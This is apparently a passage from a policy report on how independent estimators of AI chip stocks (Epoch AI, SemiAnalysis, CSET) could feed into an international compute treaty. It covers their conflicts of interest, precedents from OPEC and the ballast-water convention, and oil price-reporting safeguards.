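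Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. They would presumably lose value if a treaty limited how many chips companies could buy. Epoch AI therefore has some financial interest in whether such a treaty takes effect, and its estimates could affect whether it does. The interest may be tiny, but Epoch AI doesn't publish how large its holdings are. It does not lobby or recommend policies.

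#### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. The following month, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent, while leading models had scored less than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the test and that Epoch AI didn't disclose this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. An Epoch AI contractor then complained on the online forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

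OpenAI also owned the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see them and most of the solutions. A company with access to the answers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its score. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally.

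Besiroglu apologised and said that the contract had limited what Epoch AI could disclose, and that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with contributors. In a fuller statement, Epoch AI described a narrower restriction. It had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. The two accounts are compatible, though Epoch AI bears more of the blame in the fuller one.

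The accounts of the safeguard are less consistent. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had not seen a "hold-out set" of problems, which let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. The later statement said that Epoch AI was still finalising this set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive them without their solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled". Withholding the solutions still makes cheating much harder, but a company that has the problems can try to solve them itself.

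In its defence, Epoch AI pointed out that such a test is expensive, that it had approached several possible funders, and that clients usually own the work they commission. It was also free to test any company's models and publish the results. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they started and to publish the terms of data access. Epoch now repeats the commitment to disclose sponsorship on its funding page, which also lists later work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data.

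Epoch AI had signed a contract that let a company with an interest in the results decide when to disclose its role. The dispute doesn't prove that o3's score was wrong, and it has no direct bearing on chip counts. But compute analysts could face similar offers, because cloud companies know how many chips they have and might share figures in return for confidentiality. A government that wanted to check Epoch AI's neutrality would need to see its contracts as well as its code.

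### What SemiAnalysis sells, and to whom

SemiAnalysis, founded by Dylan Patel, may have the data closest to what a treaty would need. It advertises figures on AI chip shipments and installed chips for more than 60 customers, including every major Chinese cloud company. Its data-centre model covers over 6,500 structures and lists the customer for each megawatt. When a host on Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* mentioned rumours that the company's revenue had passed $100 million, Patel neither confirmed nor denied them.

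SemiAnalysis lists investors, large cloud companies, chip companies and policy teams among its readers. Investors give it a strong reason to be accurate. A fund that bets on Nvidia's sales using a SemiAnalysis forecast will find out within months whether the forecast was accurate, and may cancel its subscription if it wasn't. Clients can't check an estimate of China's share of world compute in the same way, because nobody publishes a true figure. Commercial pressure therefore works best on estimates that a treaty body could already test against company accounts.

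Selling to cloud and chip companies is more of a problem, because SemiAnalysis also judges their products and estimates their holdings. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other organisations have donated over $50 million in hardware for its InferenceX tests of AI chips, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. The Information reports that, by Patel's account, Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events because he had published details of an upcoming conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive praised him on stage and showed an InferenceX result that ranked Nvidia's chips highly. Days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next generation of chips, which he cites as evidence that flattery doesn't affect him. One critical note is modest evidence, but a firm afraid of Nvidia would probably not have published it.

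SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* requires staff to get approval before every trade and restricts trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities. An outside compliance firm helps run the programme. SemiAnalysis doesn't belong to FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards.

These rules mainly cover employees' own trades, but SemiAnalysis itself has since moved into investment products. In mid-2026 Tema ETFs, a New York fund company, announced an exclusive partnership with SemiAnalysis to launch exchange-traded funds covering the chip industry. On 29 July a fund called SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US securities regulator, using exemptions for private funds, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026).

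The Tema partnership soon led critics to accuse SemiAnalysis of being both player and referee, according to *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology news site TechNews. In early June SemiAnalysis had reported that co-packaged optics, which puts optical links right next to a processor, would not reach mass production until 2028 or 2029. Shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States, and at the end of the month SemiAnalysis and Tema launched a fund that invests in optical technology. The timing is awkward for an estimator with a good reputation to protect, but it doesn't show that the firm wrote its report to lower prices. SemiAnalysis may simply have believed both that the technology was late and that it would eventually pay off.

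Two of the funds have holdings relevant to a compute count. The optics fund has a stake in Anthropic through an investment vehicle, according to Tema ETFs. Tema ETFs' *China Memory Giant CXMT Becomes a Top Holding in Tema Memory ETF* announced that a memory-chip fund bought shares in the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the morning they began trading. If SemiAnalysis raised its estimate of how much memory China could make for its own AI chips, the higher estimate might raise both CXMT's share price and China's estimated compute.

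### CSET and the US government

CSET began in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). CSET announced that a further $42 million from the same funder had helped bring its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Epoch AI and CSET therefore received most of their donated money from the same grant-maker, so an average of their views would still depend on organisations with the same main funder.

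CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists donations from several companies and foundations with an interest in compute. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Apple, Microsoft and the defence contractor Leidos gave less than $200,000 each, and Nvidia less than $15,000. Companies can also join the CSET Forum, which CSET says offers early access to reports and, at the higher levels, private briefings. Staff must declare outside interests to their managers, who can remove them from a project. Nvidia's gift is too small to matter much, and CSET's ties to the US government seem a bigger threat to its neutrality than any of these donors.

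CSET belongs to Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Former staff have gone to work for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) describes advising military leaders, "directly informing the Pentagon's policies", and contributing to Congress's oversight of chip exports to China. The main speaker at its spring conference that year, *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, was Alan Estevez, who had overseen US export controls at the Commerce Department and later joined CSET's advisory board.

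CSET's policy is to provide analysis and not to lobby for specific actions, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. The difference can be small in practice. Tavenner reports that in October 2026 CSET researchers recommended which methods the US export-control bureau should let companies use to verify where their chips are. This is ordinary and useful work for a Washington think tank, but it means that a Chinese official would be asked to trust an organisation that helps the United States keep chips out of China. CSET doesn't publish a count of each country's compute, so a treaty body could leave it off the list of estimators and still read its research.

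### Americans counting American and Chinese chips

All three organisations are American, and the most contested number in a compute count would probably be China's share. Two sets of figures, both produced by Americans, already differ on whether China could block a treaty with a 90 per cent threshold if every other country joined. It could according to ChinaTalk's estimate of its share, but not according to Epoch AI's ownership data.

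The analysts don't have to be biased for the US government to affect their results. Estimates of smuggling rest largely on indictments, so American prosecutors influence them when they choose which cases to bring and what to disclose, as the Supermicro indictment showed. American researchers also spend a lot of effort on Chinese military purchasing and hidden Chinese chips, and a Chinese reader might wonder who looks as hard for chips in secret American facilities. (Sales figures should include most of those chips anyway, since Nvidia's accounts record revenue from secretive customers too.)

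Epoch AI can reply that its data are free and that a Chinese institute could rerun much of its code with other assumptions. This would help in checking the calculations, but less in checking the guesses behind them. For example, Epoch AI assumes that a certain share of smuggling is detected, and nobody has good evidence for a better number. The two governments could use the code to find exactly where they disagreed, but not to settle the disagreement. Some inputs also aren't open, notably those that Epoch AI takes from SemiAnalysis.

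The estimates themselves are a better defence, because they don't consistently favour Washington. For 2025, SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at more than three times the US Commerce Department's figure, though the department may have been counting only chips made entirely in China. The department's lower figure suits officials who want to show that export controls work. Epoch AI appears to have undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell sales outside China, which makes China's share look slightly too large. And Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who want better chip tracking, told Tavenner that nobody knows whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling remains hidden, although giving only the larger number would have been more likely to alarm Congress. The true total could be twice what investigators have found or ten times as much.

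All of this makes missing evidence a more likely source of error than deliberate distortion, though a particular close count could still be biased.

It is unclear what Chinese officials or scholars think of these estimates. Chinese financial media treat at least one of the analysts with respect. 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis创始人：CPU只是配角* introduces SemiAnalysis as a well-known research institution. But a news site quoting Patel on processor demand doesn't show that the Chinese government accepts the estimates. Beijing could also find American estimates convenient for years and object only when one hurt its interests, as Iraq did with the assessment of its oil capacity.

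The United States might not accept the analysts' estimates either. The Commerce Department has its own figures for Huawei, and the government might refuse to let a private group decide whether a treaty that the United States opposed had taken effect.

### Candidates from other countries

Several organisations outside the United States measure something related to compute, though none of them offers a direct replacement for Epoch AI's count.

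| Candidate | Based in | What it measures | Problem for a compute count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce | Taiwan | Memory prices, AI server shipments | Sells to the industry; Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | China | Computing power in China and worldwide | Works under China's industry ministry |
| OECD | France | Where cloud companies rent out AI chips | China is not a member |
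| International Energy Agency (IEA) | France | Electricity that data centres use | Includes data centres that do no AI work |

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, is probably the closest of these to SemiAnalysis. It works near the factories that package most of the world's AI chips and assemble many of the servers, so it may hear about changes in orders early. Its figures describe what the industry ships, so someone would still have to work out which country each server ended up in. Taiwan's political status could also make TrendForce an awkward choice for Beijing, although a commercial firm is easier to accept than a Taiwanese government agency.

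CAICT would add a Chinese view, but it works under the ministry that announces China's official computing total, so its estimate for China is close to a self-report. It has also given much higher figures than the American groups. A 2022 CAICT white paper put China's share of the world's computing power in 2021 at about a third. Much of the difference arises because CAICT counted ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips. Its estimates for other countries might be more useful, since it is a third party in those cases.

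The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has experience getting governments to agree on statistical definitions. Its researchers have worked on counting "cloud regions", the groups of data centres that a cloud company offers as one location, and on recording which of them rent out AI chips. That shows where customers can find AI compute, but a region with 1,000 chips counts the same as one with 100,000, and companies' private clusters aren't included. The United States helped found the OECD, so China might see it as American-led.

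The IEA already estimates data centres' electricity use, which it put at about 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, with 45 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in China. Electricity use is hard to hide, and the agency knows the subject well. But the IEA's figure for China overstates the country's share of AI compute, for the same reasons that SemiAnalysis's data on data-centre power does. China has been formally associated with the IEA since 2015 but isn't a full member. OPEC dropped the IEA as a secondary source, though their quarrel was over oil investment and wouldn't carry over to a treaty on AI compute.

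### How this mix differs from OPEC's

OPEC has never used a list made up like the available compute analysts.

| Type of organisation | OPEC's list in 2018 | OPEC's list since 2025 | Candidates for compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price reporters, news and data firms | Platts, Argus, Energy Intelligence | The same three, with Kpler, OilX and ESAI | None |
| Consultancies and market researchers | IHS Markit | IHS Markit, Wood Mackenzie | SemiAnalysis, TrendForce |
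| Official bodies | EIA, IEA | None | CAICT, OECD, IEA |
| Donor-funded groups | None | None | Epoch AI, CSET |

Price reporters have a commercial reason to stay neutral that the compute analysts mostly lack. Platts and Argus sell to both buyers and sellers of oil, so regularly favouring one side would risk losing customers on the other. SemiAnalysis has customers on both sides of the chip market, but the two sides in a treaty would be governments, and it isn't clear that Chinese state bodies buy much from it. Epoch AI gives its data away, so it has no customers to lose if China stops believing its numbers, although its donors might object.

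The estimators' nationality is probably a bigger difference. All eight of OPEC's sources come from Europe or the United States, and neither the United States, Britain nor any European Union member belongs to OPEC+. The firms' home governments may want cheap oil or sell their own, but none has a quota that the estimates could raise or lower. A compute treaty could hardly work without the United States, so the AI analysts' home government would be one of the parties whose compute they estimate.

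OPEC+ turned to an Indian company after Russia and Venezuela objected to an American one. China might similarly ask for AI compute analysts who aren't American, but they would probably be harder to find. Oil companies all over the world hire petroleum consultants, while the most detailed public work on counting AI chips comes from a handful of American groups.

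## What outside estimates could do in an AI treaty

How much a government needs to trust an estimator depends on how the estimate is used. The estimate could be binding, or apply only when a state declares nothing. A treaty body could use it to decide which declarations to question, or negotiators could use it as background and leave it out of the treaty text. An estimate too rough for one of these uses can be good enough for another.

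### One disputed figure in four roles

Suppose a treaty takes effect once its ratifiers hold 75% of world compute. An imaginary country, Norland, ratifies it and declares 1 million H100-equivalents. Outside analysts estimate 1.5 million, with a 90% interval of 1.1 million to 2 million. The other ratifiers hold 10.7 million, and states outside the treaty hold 4 million. Norland may be understating its compute because the treaty would put its declared chips under monitoring.

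Using Norland's declaration, the ratifiers hold 74.5 per cent of the total, which is too little for the treaty to be in force. Using the estimate instead raises their share to 75.3 per cent, which is enough. The result changes when the figure used for Norland crosses 1.3 million.

| Role of the estimate | Who decides | Figure for Norland | Treaty in force? | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
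| Binding | The estimators, under a rule agreed beforehand | 1.5 million | Yes | Error smaller than the margin, here 13% |
| Used if a state declares nothing | Norland, by choosing whether to declare | 1 million | No | The same, but only for silent states |
| Check on declarations | The treaty body, after hearing Norland | 1 million unless corrected | Not yet | Enough to show that a declaration is implausible |
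| Background | The negotiators | Whatever they agree | Depends on the deal | Rough |

A binding estimate would probably not be accurate enough here. Even if the analysts' interval is reliable, there is slightly more than a one-in-five chance, assuming lognormal uncertainty, that Norland has less than 1.3 million H100-equivalents. In that case the treaty would take effect too early. The count is even more sensitive to errors in the estimate for states outside the treaty. If those states held 67,000 (1.7 per cent) more H100-equivalents than the analysts thought, the ratifiers would fall short even if Norland had 1.5 million.

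Using the estimate only for states that declare nothing would not correct a false declaration. OPEC+ already has a default of this kind for Iran's capacity. Norland could look at the published estimate and declare its own figure only if that suited it better. Negotiators could discourage states from declaring nothing, for instance by using the upper end of the estimate's interval for a state whose duties grow with its compute. But states outside the treaty don't have to declare anything, so the estimate would often be the only figure for them and would need to be as accurate as a binding estimate.

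If the estimate is used as a check, it only has to show that 1 million is unlikely. The analysts' interval implies a chance of between 1 and 2 per cent that Norland has so little, which is a good reason to ask for an explanation. An error in the estimate would also do less harm, since Norland could show its records and keep its figure.

The treaty body would still have to decide how large a gap justifies questioning a state. If it questioned every declaration outside a 90% interval, and the intervals were reliable, it would question about ten out of 100 honest states. With a 98% interval it would question only about two, but Norland's interval would then start just under 1 million and its declaration would not be questioned. Epoch AI's intervals for Nvidia's Blackwell chips appear to have been too narrow, so in practice there would probably be more false alarms.

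If the estimate is only background, negotiators can choose terms that make the dispute irrelevant. At a threshold of 70 per cent, the treaty would be in force with either figure for Norland. Negotiators could also write an agreed weight for each country into an annex, which would settle the argument on the day of signing, but the weights would soon be out of date.

### Declarations and outside evidence in recent proposals

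Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start from declarations and use outside evidence to test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a central registry, updated at every sale, in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such registries to the accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks.

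In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to enter a treaty's control system through declarations, and would use detection methods to find the rest. They use Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can already trace. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently H100-equivalents) to an owner, but had traced only 15 per cent to a specific facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

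Small sites are the hardest to find. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but an image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Norland's missing 500,000 H100-equivalents would fit in 500 buildings with 1,000 each, and the cooling equipment on a building of that size looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. An estimate based on chip sales doesn't depend on building size, so it could reveal the shortfall even if nobody could find the chips.

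Baker and colleagues treat outside evidence, such as satellite images and open-source information, as a less robust supplement to six main layers of verification, which include security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Nuclear inspectors also supplement other checks with public evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the IAEA systematically collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its safeguards work.

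Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a party that doubted Norland's figure would notify Norland and the treaty's executive council. Norland would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the other party could ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved one, Norland would have to admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. If the treaty also defined a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, Norland couldn't safely ignore the question.

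A national estimate can justify questioning a country at first, but inspectors also need to know which site to visit. The procedure would work less well against the two largest holders of compute, the United States and China. They are the council's only initial members, and it acts by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and the draft lets each run an independent effort that builds on its intelligence agencies.

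Public estimates could still help those agencies. An agency that learned about Norland's hidden chips from an informant might not want to reveal its source, but its government could point to the gap between Norland's declaration and the published estimate. Governments do sometimes share such intelligence. Scher and colleagues give the example of the IAEA, which demanded a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after member states shared intelligence with it.

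### Consent to a private body's number

Governments may refuse to let a private organisation's estimate determine their legal obligations. Voters can remove a minister who negotiates a bad treaty, but not the staff of Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis. A government might also find it humiliating to explain that the country has new duties because a research group raised its estimate by 2 per cent.

OPEC's experience suggests a reply, because its members guard their control over their oil closely and still agreed to let outside firms' estimates determine whether they were keeping to their quotas. States that accept a method before they know the results have consented to the results too, much as two companies do when they let an independent valuer set the price of a sale.

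But OPEC's members risk fairly little by agreeing. OPEC can revise a monthly figure in its next report, and a country that overproduces has to promise later cuts, which it may not make. The members also control the list of sources. They were less willing to accept the capacity assessment, which was going to help set quotas for a whole year.

A treaty's entry into force is much harder to reverse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters of chips into declared facilities. If the analysts cut their estimate for Norland to 1.2 million in the fourth month, companies would already have moved chips. Other governments would also have learned where the chips were, and they would keep that information even if Norland left the treaty.

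The objection is weaker for entry into force than for duties that come later. Norland has ratified, so the estimate only determines when its promise begins to apply, and a state that hasn't ratified isn't bound regardless of the count. A premature count still removes some protection, because Norland agreed to be bound only if enough other states were. Norland would have a stronger objection if the same private figure also set a limit on its chips, because every later estimate could then change its duties.

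### A shipping treaty that relied on a private firm's data

The Ballast Water Management Convention is a closer precedent for an AI treaty than OPEC, because a private company supplied its tonnage figures. The convention needed ratifiers with 35 per cent of world merchant tonnage to enter into force. In December 2015, provisional figures suggested that they might just have passed that threshold, and industry sources told Seatrade Maritime that the difference could be as small as 0.02 to 0.03 per cent. ECO Magazine reported that the share was 34.35 per cent after IHS Maritime & Trade verified its data.

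The provisional count was therefore nearly 0.7 percentage points too high, more than twenty times the apparent margin. Some of the difference may be real change, since countries gained and lost ships between the dates of the two sets of figures.

The check kept the rules from being imposed on shipowners more than nine months early. If the provisional count had been right, the convention would have taken effect on 24 November 2016, according to IMO. The ratifiers passed 35 per cent only when Finland joined, which moved the date to 8 September 2017 (ABS, *IMO’s BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017*). The convention also takes effect only 12 months after the threshold is met, which leaves some time to find mistakes.

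Tonnage is much easier to count than compute. A merchant ship has a flag and a registered tonnage, and its owner needs the registration to trade, so a hidden ship would earn very little. Chips can still train an AI system while hidden.

Governments have argued over the meaning of tonnage too. In 1959 the members of the IMO's predecessor elected a safety committee that had to include at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations". They left out Liberia and Panama, which were among the eight countries with the most registered tonnage but were known for registering foreign-owned ships. Almost 17 months later, the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled that the election had broken the rules. Its *Advisory Opinion of 8 June 1960* (1960) used registered tonnage as the criterion and left the voters no discretion to override it. A court could similarly decide whether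 a vague compute treaty counted chips by owner or by location, but it would struggle to determine how many chips smugglers had brought into a country.

### Safeguards from the oil price business

Oil price reporting agencies offer a useful model for safeguards because their figures already have legal consequences. Traders settle contracts using oil prices assessed by Platts, Argus and similar firms. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, set out how these agencies should work in its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012), written at the request of the G20 governments and with input from OPEC and the IEA.

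The price principles do not cover estimates of oil output, but they may have encouraged Platts and Argus to be more open about their other work. Mollet and Al Muhanna found in 2018 that these were the only two of OPEC's six sources with published methodology documents.

IOSCO warned that a price assessment can be useful to oil buyers and sellers but unfit for settling a contract, especially if it depends on few transactions and much judgement. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling has the same limitation. Researchers can learn from it, but a government would have good grounds to reject a legal duty that depended on a guess about how many smugglers get caught.

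Unlike OPEC, an AI treaty could fix its list of sources before each count and allow removals only for reasons stated in advance, such as failing an audit. IOSCO proposed something similar for prices, suggesting that regulators consider banning contracts based on prices that don't follow its principles. However, fixed rules would make the list slow to improve. A list fixed in 2025 would have left out Epoch AI's chip sales data, which was first released in January 2026.

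Under the principles, agencies should also publish their methods, including their guidelines for using judgement, and give notice of any important change so that users can comment. If compute analysts did the same, a government could find the assumption it disagreed with. But a cheating government would also learn which records to hide, and SemiAnalysis would have to give away part of what it sells. Confidential contacts might stop talking. IOSCO had a similar worry that oil companies, which submit price data voluntarily, might stop if regulators acted too hastily. Its principles therefore include a more private safeguard, under which agencies keep their data and the reasons for their judgements for at least five years and show them to regulators.

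Setting the averaging rule in advance stops governments from choosing between the mean and the median after seeing which one they prefer, but it also means nobody can override the rule when it gives an obviously bad answer. IOSCO asks agencies to state beforehand what they will do if they have too little data, or if one company supplies a large share of it. A compute treaty would need such a provision for Nvidia, because most of the estimates would get worse at the same time if the company stopped reporting its data-centre revenue separately.

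A period for objections gives states a chance to correct mistakes, but it takes time. Under the principles, a complainant dissatisfied with an agency's answer can turn to an independent third party within six months of complaining. If the world's stock of compute triples each year, it grows by more than 70 per cent in six months, so a treaty would need a shorter period. The agency also appoints the third party, an arrangement governments probably wouldn't accept. They could instead agree on a panel beforehand and require objectors to bring evidence that inspectors can check, such as chips' serial numbers. Without this requirement, objections could turn into bargaining, as may be happening with Iraq's oil capacity.

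IOSCO's rules on conflicts of interest would also be useful, because they require agencies to keep price assessment separate from other business that could influence it. Under such rules, SemiAnalysis would have to keep the people who produced its treaty figures away from its investment products. The rules offer less protection against governments, which can drop an estimator from the list or cut off its access to officials. A treaty could give estimators fixed terms and pay them from a common budget that no single state could withhold. But then a poor estimator would be hard to remove, and all the estimators would depend on the parties for money.

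Agencies must also publish a yearly report by an outside auditor, who checks whether the agency followed its stated method and IOSCO's principles but doesn't establish whether its prices were right. Such an auditor could have approved Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

The principles are voluntary, and some critics wanted more when they appeared. The energy consultant Liz Bossley argued in *Oil price reporting agencies' principles won't deter manipulation, say critics* that the industry was too important to leave unregulated. According to the futures-industry magazine MarketVoice (2015), three years later the four main agencies were all working to implement the principles, and IOSCO decided it didn't need further yearly reviews. This is evidence that the agencies took the procedures seriously, but not that manipulation fell.

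### How legal effect can spoil a measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. IOSCO cites cases of traders sending price agencies false reports to benefit their own contracts. It also cites the settlements over LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that banks had manipulated. OPEC's members have milder options, such as classing a doubtful field's output as condensate.

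Compute estimates may be especially vulnerable because much of the evidence, such as customs records and Nvidia's comments to investors, is produced for other purposes. If this evidence affected a country's weight in a treaty, companies and officials would have a reason to merge categories, describe goods vaguely or publish less, as Iraq did when its oil figures were in dispute. An estimator's accuracy before a treaty therefore might not predict its accuracy afterwards.

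Buyers might also switch to chips that the count undervalues, such as the H20, which has a large memory. By rated speed, about 107 H20s equal 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which 14 H20s with 96 gigabytes each would exceed. The memory limit makes evasion harder, but outside estimators would have to know more about which chips each country had.

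Analysts might also hesitate to publish an outlying estimate if it could keep a treaty from taking effect.

Giving a measure legal effect can also improve it. IHS checked its tonnage data more thoroughly because a treaty depended on them. An AI treaty could require chip makers to open their sales records, and Scher and colleagues suggest having inspectors check samples of the records. Estimators with access to them would make fewer mistakes, but their figures would rely more on what companies in the member states reported.

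An estimate that only triggers questions should stay reliable longer than a binding one, because a state gains less by distorting it. If Norland misled the analysts, it could avoid an inquiry, but it couldn't change the count. The treaty body could also keep some tests secret, for instance by comparing declarations with electricity data it hadn't said it would use. Governments would find it harder to prepare for such tests, but they would have to answer questions based on a method they hadn't seen.
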